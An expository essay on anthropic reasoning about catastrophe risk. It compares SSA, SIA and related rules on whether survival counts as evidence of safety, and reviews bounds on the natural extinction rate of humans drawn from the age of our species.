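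Jack's data are fixed and he doesn't know the true rate, so he needs to compare planets with records like his. About 2,800 of the safer planets have survived with exactly two eruptions, while the expected number of dangerous planets with that record is 0.55. So on nearly all planets with a record like Jack's, the true rate is the recorded one. His posterior isn't biased, because planets with his record don't tend to have a higher P than he believes.

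If Jack starts with a uniform prior instead of two hypotheses, his estimate is (2 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 12.5%. This is a little higher than the recorded 9.1% only because of the prior. Someone who started with the same prior and saw two heads in 22 coin flips would also estimate 12.5%.

The rare survivors on dangerous planets will still be badly wrong about their safety. Ćirković's warning applies to them: they can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow, but they can't expect to find traces of one from yesterday. They haven't reasoned badly, though, because as Brewer and colleagues point out, correct methods mislead anyone who happens to get freakish data. For example, someone born in Monaco who reasoned like Alice, the prisoner from Wales, would put the chance that Monaco has more people than the United States at 3/4. Freakish datasets are usually hypothetical in ordinary statistics, but in problems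 about observers somebody may actually be looking at one.

### Did Earth survive, or did somewhere survive?

All of these calculations count survival as evidence, which the other side disputes. Tegmark and Bostrom argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that observers necessarily live in places that happened to escape destruction. To them, the long history of life on Earth therefore doesn't seem to rule out even the hypothesis that catastrophes sterilise the average region of space every 10,000 years.

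The simplest argument that survival is no evidence of safety is that people could never observe their own extinction, so they should not be surprised to find that they have survived. This is hard to accept when a decision depends on it. Suppose a traveller has to cross a gorge by one of two rope bridges. One fails on one crossing in six and the other on five in six, but nobody knows which is which. The traveller picks one at random, gets across and now has to go back. If survival were no evidence, either bridge would be as good as the other. But travellers who return by the same bridge have a 72% chance of surviving the return crossing, compared with 28% for those who switch.

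A better defence is that the traveller existed before the crossing, whereas no humans existed before Earth's history began. If there are enough planets, observers will arise on some of them even when the hazard is severe, and they will all find that their own planet survived. Brewer and colleagues give the probability that observers exist somewhere as 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where N is the number of planets and s is each planet's chance of producing observers. They and Bostrom hold that our existence is evidence only against hypotheses that make this probability small.

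This can reverse the result of the 22-period example. Suppose there are a million planets, all with the same P, and observers appear only at the end of the 22 periods. The chance that at least one planet has observers is 86% if P is 1/2 and practically 100% if P is 1/11. Survival now favours P = 1/11 by only about 1.2 to 1, compared with 79,000 to 1 before. The eruption count still favours P = 1/2 by 15 to 1, so the combined evidence favours P = 1/2, the more dangerous hypothesis, by about 13 to 1. This version has an anthropic shadow that does not result from neglecting a base rate.

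This depends on every planet having the same P. If half of the million planets had one rate and half had the other, nearly all the survivors would be on the safer planets, and survival would again favour P = 1/11 by 79,000 to 1. Eruptions depend on a planet's interior, so their rate could easily differ between planets. If the hazard came from a law of physics, its rate might well be the same everywhere.

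In *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, Arthur and Nicholson (2024) model planets that differ in how long they stay inhabited. In their simplest model, each planet is a die rolled once, and the number it shows is how long the planet stays inhabited. With ten-sided dice, the average is 5.5 at the start. By the fifth step, all the dice showing less than 5 have gone, and the average of the rest is 7.5. None of the dice has changed, so Arthur and Nicholson call the rise a sampling artefact. But the same artefact makes survival informative, because anyone handed a surviving die at the fifth step should expect an average of 7.5 rather than 5.5. If this model fully explained why life on Earth has persisted, the reason would be some unspecified helpful feature or "dumb luck". Arthur and Nicholson favour a different model, in which life keeps some of its diversity through each near-fatal collapse, so inhabited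 planets tend to become more stable with age.

Even with a shared rate, the argument applies less widely than Tegmark and Bostrom suggest. If catastrophes sterilised a region every 10,000 years on average, its chance of lasting four billion years would be e⁻⁴⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. We would expect a survivor only if the universe were infinite or the number of suitable regions had about 174,000 digits or more. Otherwise, our survival is evidence against such a high rate.

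Some recent work assumes without argument that survival is uninformative. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model why humans have found no sign of other civilisations. In their model, life on each planet either advances to the next stage or falls back. They remark in passing that life's advance to intelligence on Earth, when it might have gone extinct, allows no "meaningful deductions" about how probable that advance was. But in the same passage they treat survival as evidence, setting the chance of extinction at 10% in their main example because life came through several mass extinctions and so "proved rather resilient".

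The 2010 paper's formulas support this second judgement. If we start with a uniform prior on how often disasters are lethal and count survival as evidence, the estimated probability that a disaster is lethal is 1/(k + 2) after k survived disasters. The estimate is 1/2 for a planet that has never had a disaster and 1/7 for one that has survived five. A history of survived disasters is therefore reassuring about how deadly such events are, but not about how often they happen.

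### What each side has to defend

Thomas's argument depends on the premise that people should match their beliefs to the known chances. If Jill is told that P is 1/2, before looking at the rocks she should think it 50% likely that any given period had an eruption. This premise has an odd consequence, though, when a chance event affects how many people exist.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world will have 10 people (heads) or 30 (tails), and Jacob is one of them either way. Someone in this world who doesn't yet know which person they are then learns that they are Jacob. The probability of this is 1 in 10 in the smaller world and 1 in 30 in the larger one. If they gave heads a probability of 1/2 beforehand, they now have to give it 3/4. To arrive at 1/2 now, they would have had to start at 1/4, despite knowing that the coin was fair. They can give heads its known chance of 1/2 either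 before or after they learn who they are, but not both.

Thomas applies the rule after people know who they are, because they normally do know this and he thinks the rule should hold in normal situations. He accepts whatever this implies for someone with no idea who, where or when they are. If the rule applied only before people knew who they were, they could not judge an ordinary coin flip without working out how the result might affect population size. Thomas expects this choice to be controversial, and it is the point that defenders of anthropic shadow have the most room to dispute.

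That defender has to treat the survival of observers on some planet, rather than on Earth in particular, as the relevant evidence. This leads to a strange disagreement between Jack and Jill. Suppose again that there are a million planets with the same P, each watched by a Martian on a neighbouring planet. Jill would have been watching Earth whether or not it survived, so for her the record favours P = 1/11 over P = 1/2 by 5,150 to 1. For Jack, it favours P = 1/2 by 13 to 1. They disagree even though they have studied the same rocks, can tell each other everything they know, and have made no arithmetic mistakes.

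If Jack counts the Martians among the people he might have been, he ends up close to Jill's answer. Most Martians would be looking at dead planets if P were 1/2, so it would be surprising for him to find himself on a living one. The anthropic shadow remains only if he restricts the comparison to observers whose planets survived.

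## How assumptions about being a typical observer change the answer

The rule Jack follows for self-locating evidence determines whether he should compare himself only with observers whose planets survived. The rules are easier to compare in a simpler example.

Suppose a planet goes through one period of danger. If the planet is safe, its people are certain to survive, and if it is dangerous, they have a 10% chance. The two possibilities are equally likely at first. One billion people live before the danger and, if the planet survives, three billion live after it. You find yourself living after it.

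A Martian who watched the planet survive would put the odds at 10 to 1 in favor of it being safe, because survival is ten times as probable on a safe planet. If your own odds are lower, the difference is an anthropic shadow.

### From 10 to 1 down to even odds

The self-indication assumption (SIA) treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses under which there are more observers like you. The expected number of people living after the danger is 3 billion if the planet is safe and 0.3 billion if it is dangerous, so the odds are 10 to 1 that it is safe. Adding more planets of the same type multiplies both numbers equally, so the odds stay the same.

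Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. Suppose there is only one inhabited planet and the class includes everyone who ever lives on it. If the planet is safe, the chance of finding yourself after the danger is 3/4. If it is dangerous, the chance is 0.075, because there is a 10% chance that anyone lives after the danger and, if so, a 3/4 chance that you are one of them. The odds are again 10 to 1 that the planet is safe.

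The odds for "safe" fall if there are very many planets, all of the same type. On safe planets, three quarters of all people live after the danger. But for every 100 dangerous planets, 100 billion people live before the danger and only 30 billion after it, on the ten planets that survive. The chance of being one of those 30 billion is 30/130, or 23%, so the odds for "safe" are 0.75/0.23, or 3.25 to 1. A few planets are enough to produce most of this drop. The odds are 6.5 to 1 with two planets and 3.8 to 1 with ten.

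Finally, suppose the reference class contains only people who live after the danger, and you take it for granted that some exist. You were then certain to find yourself after the danger whichever type of planet you live on, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. This is the strongest form of the anthropic shadow, in which you learn nothing about your planet's type from having survived.

According to *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), if you were not the observer you are, you would have been a different member of the reference class under SSA, but would not have existed under SIA. This difference hardly matters when there is only one planet, because if it dies there are no later people for you to be. It matters a lot when there are many planets, since there will be survivors somewhere whatever happens on yours.

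Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, finds the same pattern in a model of how easily life begins. If there is only one place where life could start, an observer's existence is evidence that life starts easily under both SSA and SIA. Barlow finds this somewhat remarkable, since observers can't observe that they don't exist. With a very large number of places, an observer who follows SSA learns nothing from existing, but one who follows SIA learns as much as in the one-place case.

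*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* (2023), by Jessica Taylor, finds no anthropic shadow under SSA in an example with a single planet. People who believe in the shadow might expect SSA to produce one there, as Taylor did before doing the calculation. In the example, a world has survived a cold war whose chance of causing extinction was either 99% or 10%, and equal numbers of people live before and after the war. SSA and SIA both give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. They agree whenever all the hypotheses that are still possible imply the same total number of people. Taylor asks anyone who still believes in the shadow to state a rule precise enough to apply to other cases, so that others can see what else it implies.

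A reader replied with an example of 100 planets that all face the same risk. At the higher risk, one planet survives, so 1 person in 101 lives after the war. At the lower risk, 90 planets survive, so 90 people in 190 do. SSA then gives odds of 48 to 1 in favor of the lower risk, about half the odds that SIA gives. There is a shadow in this case, but survival is still strong evidence for the lower risk.

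### The doomsday argument

The shadow that remains under SSA comes from the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out sooner than other evidence suggests. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) gives an example with round numbers. Humanity is equally likely to die out early, after 100 billion people have lived, or to last until 100 quadrillion have lived. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Under SSA, the chance of being that person is one in 100 billion if humanity dies out early and one in 100 quadrillion if it doesn't. The odds in favor of early extinction therefore rise from even to a million to one.

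The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels this effect. The longer future contains a million times as many people, so under SIA your existence favours it by a million to one. Your place in the order of births favours the shorter future by the same factor, which brings the odds back to even.

People on the planet in the main example could use the doomsday argument before the danger arrives. With very many planets of one type, the share of all people who live before the danger is 1/4 if the planets are safe and 100/130, or 77%, if they are dangerous. Starting from even odds, someone who follows SSA and finds themselves living before the danger will therefore think the planets are about 3.1 times as likely to be dangerous as safe. Survival then multiplies the odds for "safe" by ten, as it does for the Martian, but this raises them to only about 3.25 to 1.

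| Rule | Odds for "safe" before the danger | Odds for "safe" after the danger |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, any number of planets | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| SSA, one planet, everyone counts | 1 to 3.7 | 10 to 1 |
| SSA, very many planets of one type, everyone counts | 1 to 3.1 | 3.25 to 1 |
| SSA, only people at the same stage count, and their existence is taken as given | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If there is only one planet, the doomsday argument makes people pessimistic before the danger but has no effect afterwards, because a planet that has survived has a total population of four billion whether it was safe or not. If there are many planets, the argument can still affect people after the danger, because they don't know how many people live elsewhere, and that number depends on whether the planets are safe.

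In a discussion of Thomas's later paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that SSA produces a shadow once there are two planets. In the example, the risk was either 50% or 10%, and a survivor gave the higher risk a probability of 38.5% under SSA and 35.7% under SIA. trammell, a researcher at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, replied that it was wrong to call this an anthropic shadow. In trammell's view, people learn as much from survival as they would from a run of days without rain, and the difference comes from a doomsday argument they had already accepted.

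The size of the effect depends on whether your planet's survival is correlated with the total number of observers. If half of the planets are safe and half are dangerous, the total is the same whichever kind you live on. Three billion people live after the danger on each safe planet, against an average of 0.3 billion on each dangerous one, so if you live after the danger, SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 that your planet is safe. Bystanders, who live elsewhere and never face the danger, also weaken the effect. If the reference class includes ten billion of them per planet, the odds rise from 3.25 to 1 to about 8 to 1, and with 100 billion bystanders per planet they are 9.7 to 1.

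The person who raised the two-planet case concluded that shadows of this kind are probably never large. That seems too strong if most people live after the danger. For very many planets of one type, let r be the number of people who live after the danger on a surviving planet for each person who lives before it, and let s be the chance of surviving on a dangerous planet. SSA gives odds for "safe" of:

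(1 + rs) / (s × (1 + r))

With r = 3 and s = 0.1, this is 3.25. If survivors have a long future, so that r is 999, it is 1.01, an almost complete shadow. So someone who follows SSA and expects surviving civilizations to last a long time can't dismiss the shadow as small for a hazard that is the same everywhere.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that SIA does not refute the doomsday argument, even though it gives more weight to universes with larger populations. The paper takes account of how observers might be spread through the universe, and puts the present risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, or about 18% per century. In Thomas's example, however, the cancellation is exact.

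### Who counts as being in the same position

Even odds in the planet example require a narrow reference class. Crisford (2022) argues in *Against Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow depends on two assumptions that the 2010 paper doesn't state: that there are a very large number of inhabited planets, and that the reference class contains only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do.

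Crisford accepts the first assumption as reasonable, but finds the second arbitrary and hard even to define. "The same point" might mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years after language appeared. With a wider class of observers, Crisford recovers the ordinary estimate from the historical record, along with a doomsday argument.

Bostrom, who later co-wrote the 2010 paper, holds in *Anthropic Bias* that conclusions about observers are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of reference class. He rejects the doomsday argument because it fails this test. Crisford argues that the anthropic shadow fails it too, since it needs a very exclusive class, whereas the doomsday argument needs a very inclusive one.

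Bostrom's test is also a problem for anyone who uses SSA to argue against the shadow. With many planets of one type, the odds in the example are 1 to 1 if only survivors count, 3.25 to 1 if everyone on the planets counts, and nearly 10 to 1 if there are enough bystanders. None of these passes the test. Critics of the shadow have a stronger case if they accept SIA, if there is only one planet, or if planets differ in their risk.

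You can also reach even odds for a single planet by treating your own existence as certain, because you could never have observed anything else. Jonas Moss, replying to Crisford, at first defended this approach. He imagined someone who is shown the history of a world chosen at random after all the worlds where a catastrophe turned the sky green have been thrown out. That person should allow for the missing worlds.

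Crisford replied that the comparison fits only if there are many worlds to choose from. If there is just one, you are not guaranteed to see anything. Crisford also used a game of Russian roulette to make the same point as the two rope bridges. One of the two guns is far deadlier than the other, and players who survive a shot do much better to keep the same gun than to switch.

Moss came to agree that it looks incoherent to treat existence as certain when learning about the guns but not when deciding what to do next, and later withdrew the original objection. Moss was still uncomfortable with "pretending we could have observed non-existence".

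Crisford also objects that many people take the apparent fine tuning of physics for life as evidence of many universes. If our existence needed no explanation, the fine tuning would not be evidence of anything. This is a problem for anyone who accepts both the case for many universes and an anthropic shadow on a single planet, but it won't persuade someone who doubts the case for many universes.

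### Choosing a forecast in advance

People living before the danger can decide what they would like survivors to believe, whatever survivors actually believe. Suppose they must choose the probability p that forecasters after the danger will give to the planet having been safe. A forecast scores 1 − (1 − p)² if the planet was safe and 1 − p² if it was dangerous, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. If nobody survives, there is no forecast and no score.

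There is a 50% chance that the planet is safe and a 5% chance that it is dangerous but survives, so the expected score is:

0.5 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.05 × (1 − p²)

The expected score is highest, at 0.50, when p = 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. A forecast of 1/2 would give an expected score of 0.41. Before the danger, people who planned to reason with an anthropic shadow afterwards would therefore want to stop themselves from doing so, which suggests that the reasoning is inconsistent.

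The same argument applies to a series of dangers. A coin either always lands on its harmless side or lands on its deadly side half the time, and both possibilities start out equally probable. After seven harmless flips, someone who learns nothing from survival will still put the risk that the next flip is deadly at 25%. Someone deciding before the first flip what to forecast after seven harmless ones would do best to choose 1/258, the same as if the coin's other side were not deadly.

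The argument would still hold if the people who lose survived instead of dying but could never act or make a forecast again, because the scores and the best plan would be the same.

This argument is strong for dangers that people can see coming, but weaker for those in the distant past, because no human was around to make plans before the asteroid impacts and eruptions of the last four billion years. Someone could imagine making such a plan, but they would have to say what they would have believed before they existed, and SSA and SIA give different answers to that question.

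With many planets, the best plan also depends on how the planner combines the scores. Suppose again that all the planets are of one type and every survivor makes a forecast. A planner who wants the highest total score should choose odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the planets being safe, because safe planets would have ten times as many survivors. One who wants the highest average score among survivors should choose 1 to 1. If people who lived before the danger count as scoring zero, a planner who wants the highest average over everyone should choose 3.25 to 1. These odds match those from SIA, the survivors-only class and SSA, respectively. So the argument from planning rules out a shadow on a single planet, but with many planets the disagreement about belief becomes one about which score to maximise.

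### When known chances should guide belief

Thomas offers a reason to prefer 10 to 1 that doesn't depend on a reference class. The reason is that in ordinary situations, where people know who and when they are, they should match their beliefs to the known chances. This premise, which Thomas develops from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, also supports the case against the shadow.

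The 70 billionth person, who knows there is a 50% chance of early extinction, should therefore think it 50% likely. Before learning that they were the 70 billionth, they would have had to be almost certain of a long future. Thomas admits that such confidence looks ridiculous, but replies that having no idea who or when you are is also a ridiculous position, so surprising conclusions about it shouldn't worry us much.

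In the planet example, suppose that chance determines both a planet's type and whether it survives, with known probabilities. Given that your planet survived, the probability that it is safe is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 10/11 (odds of 10 to 1). This result doesn't depend on how many other planets there are or how many people will live after you.

SIA gives the same odds, but Thomas thinks its usual defence is weak. That defence supposes that the people who exist were drawn at random from a stock of possible people, so that each possible person has a better chance of existing in a larger world. Thomas doubts that much would follow from this picture even if it were taken seriously as cosmology. Ćirković, who led the 2010 paper arguing for the shadow, had long before rejected SIA, one of the rules that would remove it. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković judged several arguments for SIA to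 be flawed or inconclusive at best.

SIA's best-known problem is illustrated by Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who is sure, without making any observations, that the universe has a huge population. Barlow notes that with some plausible extensions, the same reasoning makes it certain that the universe is infinite.

Thomas's theory has a version of this problem. Suppose the 100 quadrillion people in the longer future consisted of a million distant groups, each an exact copy of the 100 billion people who would exist if humanity died out early. Nobody could then tell which group they were in, and the theory would favour the longer future by a million to one. Thomas accepts this, but points out that ordinary coin flips are unaffected as long as the number of copies doesn't depend on the result.

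SSA has strange consequences too. Barlow describes a universe with two zones. Observers arise at a known rate in the first zone, and the rate in the second is either low or high, with equal probability. Suppose the known rate and the low rate are both 0.1% per planet and the high rate is 10%. An observer who follows SSA and discovers that they live in the first zone becomes 98% sure that the rate in the second is low, despite learning nothing about conditions there. An observer who follows SIA starts out only 2% sure that the rate is low, because a high rate would mean many more observers, and the same discovery raises the probability to 50%, which is the known chance. The shadow that SSA produces with many planets comes from a similar mistake, in which your evidence about your own planet is mixed up with a guess about how many people live on the others.

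Thomas's principle works best when there are known chances, but nobody knows the chance that the laws of physics make a certain hazard common. Thomas suggests that when people call two such hypotheses "equally likely", they usually mean equally likely for someone who already knows their place in the world, and on that reading the odds are again 10 to 1. Someone who follows SSA applies the equal probabilities before knowing anything about their own place. Part of the disagreement is about which of these "equally probable" means in the planet example.

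### Existing and being selected

A newer proposal tries to combine the two approaches. It builds on *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006). In Neal's method, your evidence is that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. If every person has the same tiny chance ε of having those memories, the probability that such a person exists is roughly ε times the number of people in your situation. In the planet example, this gives odds of 10 to 1, as SIA does.

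Brewer and colleagues object that this method leads to strong conclusions from almost no evidence. They consider how Alice, the lifelong prisoner in their example, should estimate how often life begins on suitable planets. If her prior gives equal weight to every power of ten, Neal's method makes her 99.9% sure that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, merely because she exists.

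Their alternative, Full Indexical Conditioning, calculates the likelihood by multiplying the probability that Alice exists by a second factor, the probability that she is the one selected from the reference class, given that she exists. They imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories without knowing which observer the user will be. With this method, Alice learns little from her existence except that observers were reasonably likely to arise somewhere.

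Brewer and colleagues don't apply their method to the safe-or-dangerous planet, but the calculation is short. For very many planets of one type, with populations in billions per planet:

- **Safe:** 3ε × 1/4 = 0.75ε
- **Dangerous:** 0.3ε × 1/1.3 = 0.23ε

The odds are 3.25 to 1, the same as under SSA with everyone counted. With only one planet, the likelihood is 0.75ε if it is safe and 0.075ε if it is dangerous, so the odds are 10 to 1 that it is safe. The method also gives 10 to 1 if half the planets are safe and half are dangerous.

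It doesn't support even odds. Brewer and colleagues require the reference class to include everyone the question concerns. A question about how many people survive the danger concerns people both before and after it, so a class of only survivors is too small.

They also hold that enlarging the class further makes no real difference, because a larger class only adds factors for other unknown proportions. But in this example, adding ten billion bystanders per planet raises the odds to about 8 to 1, as it does under SSA. They could reply that the larger class adds the evidence that you live on one of the threatened planets and are not a bystander. This favours "safe", because safe planets have more people. That explains the change, but someone whose class seemed large enough could still get the wrong odds by leaving out the bystanders.

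Full Indexical Conditioning also keeps the doomsday argument. If N is the number of humans who will ever live, the likelihood is proportional to 1/N for every N large enough to include you, which is mild evidence against a very large future population. The forecast depends on the group it covers. You come later in the order of births if you count the whole genus *Homo* than if you count only *Homo sapiens*, so you can expect more births still to come in the larger group.

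The method also applies to the past. If Alice knew that she was the last human alive, that would be evidence against a large past population. Brewer and colleagues accept this but add that the evidence would hardly matter, because she would know far more about the past than people today know about the future. Likewise, in the planet example, someone with good independent evidence about the danger would have little need for any of these rules.

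## What the age of the human species says about natural extinction risk

The human species has survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. The record covers every natural hazard at once, including any that scientists have yet to discover, whereas adding up separate estimates for asteroids, eruptions and other hazards could miss some.

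### From 200,000 years to a yearly bound

The calculation assumes a constant hazard rate of μ per year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of lasting at least t years is then e^(−μt), the continuous version of the (1 − h)ⁿ used in the hospital example. If the rate has varied, the same formula gives a bound on its average.

At a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, a species has a 99.8% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take this as their baseline. They then ask how high the rate would have to be to make the same record ten times less probable, or a million times less probable. As the baseline is so close to 1, the two bounds solve e^(−μt) = 0.1 and e^(−μt) = 0.000001:

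μ = ln(10) / 200,000 = 2.30 / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year

μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 = 13.8 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,500 a year

The paper rounds the second figure to 1 in 14,000. Over a century, the two bounds are about 0.1% and 0.7%. The method is the rule of three with different cut-offs, so doubling the length of the record would halve both bounds.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Bound at relative likelihood 0.1 | Bound at relative likelihood 0.000001 |
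|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,500 |
| Older fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

The bottom row gives an upper limit on the extinction rate for a whole genus, which could well be lower than the rate for a single species. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, and the genus survived because at least one branch did.

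*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) gives a best guess instead of an upper bound, about 1 in 600,000 a year. It uses 1/(3n), one of the standard formulas for events that have never happened, with the same 200,000 years as n.

### What the bounds don't say

A relative likelihood compares how well two rates predict the record, so a value of 0.1 does not mean there is a 10% chance that the rate is that high. A rate of 1 in 14,500 a year makes 200,000 years of survival a million times less probable than the baseline rate does, so the record shifts the odds between those two rates by a factor of a million toward the baseline. Someone who started with even odds would then give the higher rate about one chance in a million, while someone who started out thinking the higher rate 1,000 times more probable would give it about one chance in 1,000.

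We need a prior to get a posterior for the whole range of rates. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 is 10%. With a prior that gives equal weight to every power of ten between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100, it is about 0.6%. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the risk is "likely" below 1 in 87,000 and "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000, they are assuming that nobody has a strong prior reason to expect a high rate. That assumption seems fair for natural hazards, but it doesn't come from the likelihoods.

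### How long it takes to become an observer

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worry that an observation selection effect could weaken their bounds. A species has to develop language, writing and science before it can date its own fossils. If this always takes a long time, any species that can date its fossils will find that it has survived for a long time, even if most species like it died out early.

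They call the ability to collect and analyse data about one's own survival "observerhood", a property that a machine could have as well as a species. Let S be the time a species takes to reach it and T the time until the species dies out. The corrected likelihood is the chance that the species lasts at least t years, given that it becomes an observer before it dies out:

P(T > t | T > S, μ)

The answer depends on how S varies, and the paper tries four models:

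- **Constant chance:** observerhood arrives in a single step that is equally likely in any year, such as a lucky mutation that makes language possible.
- **Rising chance:** there is still a single step, but it becomes more likely with time, perhaps because a growing population speeds up cultural change.
- **Several steps:** tools, culture and language have to develop one after another, each with its own constant chance.
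- **Fixed wait:** observerhood always takes exactly the same number of years.

Under the constant-chance model, the correction makes little difference. The table shows both bounds for a record of 200,000 years.

| Average wait for observerhood | Bound at relative likelihood 0.1 | Bound at relative likelihood 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,500 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 13,600 |
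| 200,000 years | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 12,300 |
| Vastly longer than the record | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

Even if observers take billions of years to appear on average, the corrected likelihood only rises from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt) × e^(−μt). The exponential falls much faster than 1 + μt grows, so the weaker bound changes by a factor of 1.7 and the stricter one by only 1.2.

When extinction comes quickly, the few species that become observers must have done so quickly too. Suppose species take a million years on average to become observers but last only 1,000 years on average. About one species in 1,000 becomes an observer before dying out, and those that do take about 1,000 years on average, so their past would be very short. A species that has existed for 200,000 years can therefore still rule out such a high extinction rate.

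The rising-chance and several-step models give similar results when there is a reasonable chance of an early start. The correction becomes large only when an early start is almost impossible. For example, the rising-chance model makes a record of about 200,000 years typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,500 a year only if the chance rises extremely steeply. Fewer than one in a trillion of the species that became observers would then have done so within 10,000 years, and about 1% within 100,000 years.

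### A fixed wait

The fixed-wait model is the extreme case. If a species always takes τ years to reach observerhood, the corrected likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after the wait count as evidence. With a wait of 195,000 years, 5,000 years are left, and the weaker bound rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200. If the wait is the full 200,000 years, the likelihood is 1 for every rate, so the record provides no evidence about the rate.

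Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. They imagine an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year and a fixed wait of 200,000 years before humans become observers. The paper puts the chance of surviving the wait at 1 in 200 million, but the correct figure is e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 485 million. They ask why, if we accept that humans survived such unlikely odds, we should rule out that they became observers unusually early.

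The slip doesn't weaken this argument. At the same extinction rate, a species has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. So if the chance of developing science within 10,000 years were higher than about 1 in 180 million, early observers would outnumber those who took 200,000 years. Anyone who keeps the fixed-wait model has to be confident that the chance is lower.

Archaeology gives some support to the idea that the timing could have been different. Symbolic art and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but parts of Africa have signs of art and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago. Some human groups were therefore more than 100,000 years ahead of others.

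Many steps separate art from fossil dating, though, and the later ones may have depended on the climate. Baum notes that the mild period that began about 10,000 years ago may have been crucial for the rise of civilization. If science could develop only in such a period, its timing would not have been a matter of chance from year to year. But our species had already lived through one earlier warm period, between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago. If civilization had begun then, its scientists would have found a much shorter human past, so even this account doesn't require a wait of nearly 200,000 years.

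### Thomas's objection to the correction

Thomas thinks the correction is a mistake under all four models, because it takes for granted that humans became observers before dying out. That fact is itself evidence about the extinction rate. In the example with an average wait of a million years, a species has about a 0.1% chance of becoming an observer if the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 99% chance if it is 1 in 100 million. The existence of human observers therefore favours the lower rate by nearly 1,000 to 1 before anyone looks at the length of the record.

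We also know more than that humans became observers at some point. We know that they had done so by now, and that they are still here. The likelihood of all this evidence is:

P(T ≥ t and S ≤ t | μ) = P(S ≤ t | T ≥ t, μ) × P(T ≥ t | μ) = F(t) × e^(−μt)

F(t) is the chance that a species becomes an observer within t years if it lasts that long. For natural hazards, this chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare one rate with another, and the correction leaves their relative likelihoods unchanged. This is true even if becoming an observer always takes 200,000 years.

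Snyder-Beattie and colleagues might reply that any observer would find that its species had survived long enough. Thomas answers, as in Jack's case, that people had to discover this, and that what they discovered is evidence of a low extinction rate.

Thomas's argument is stronger, because the reply works best if every species that might produce observers faces the same extinction rate, and natural extinction rates differ between species. But the choice between the argument and the reply hardly matters unless the time it takes for observers to appear is nearly fixed.

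### Other species and past catastrophes

The extinction rates of other species provide a check that depends less on this argument, since most of those species could have died out and humans would still have been around to study the fossils. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per species each year. Other estimates are lower, some by a factor of more than ten.

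Human relatives seem to have died out somewhat faster than typical mammals. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for species in the human lineage is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant hazard rate, those medians correspond to extinction risks of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million a year. Our species probably drove some of the others to extinction, so not all of this risk was natural.

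These rates are all well below 1 in 87,000. But the highest mammal estimate is above 1 in 870,000, which is another reason not to rely on the bound from the whole genus.

Mass extinctions are rarer still, with 18 in the past 541 million years (including the five largest), or about one every 30 million years. Impacts by asteroids more than 5 km wide and flood basalts (vast lava flows) also occur too rarely to contradict the bounds.

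Large volcanic eruptions are the only hazard on the paper's list with an estimated frequency close to its bounds. Estimates of how often a volcano throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 1.1 million years to once in 17,000. The higher frequency is slightly below the paper's strictest bound of 1 in 14,500, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it exceeds that bound. It is about five times the weaker bound of 1 in 87,000.

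At that frequency, we would expect about 12 such eruptions in 200,000 years. If every such eruption were fatal to the species, the chance of humans lasting that long would have been about 1 in 130,000. The simpler explanation is that humans can survive most eruptions of this size. Baum lists four from the past 100,000 years, in Indonesia, New Zealand, Japan and Guatemala.

### How close Toba came

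Toba, in Indonesia, erupted about 74,000 years ago and threw out roughly ten times the material needed to count as a super-eruption. It is the best available test of whether humans have only narrowly escaped natural extinction. If very few people survived Toba, our species has been extremely lucky at least once, and similar eruptions could be very dangerous.

The idea that humans nearly went extinct dates from the 1990s, when some researchers linked the Toba eruption to a sharp fall in the human population. One later climate model estimated global cooling of 8 to 17°C. A more recent one estimated less than 4°C of cooling in the parts of Africa where people lived, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

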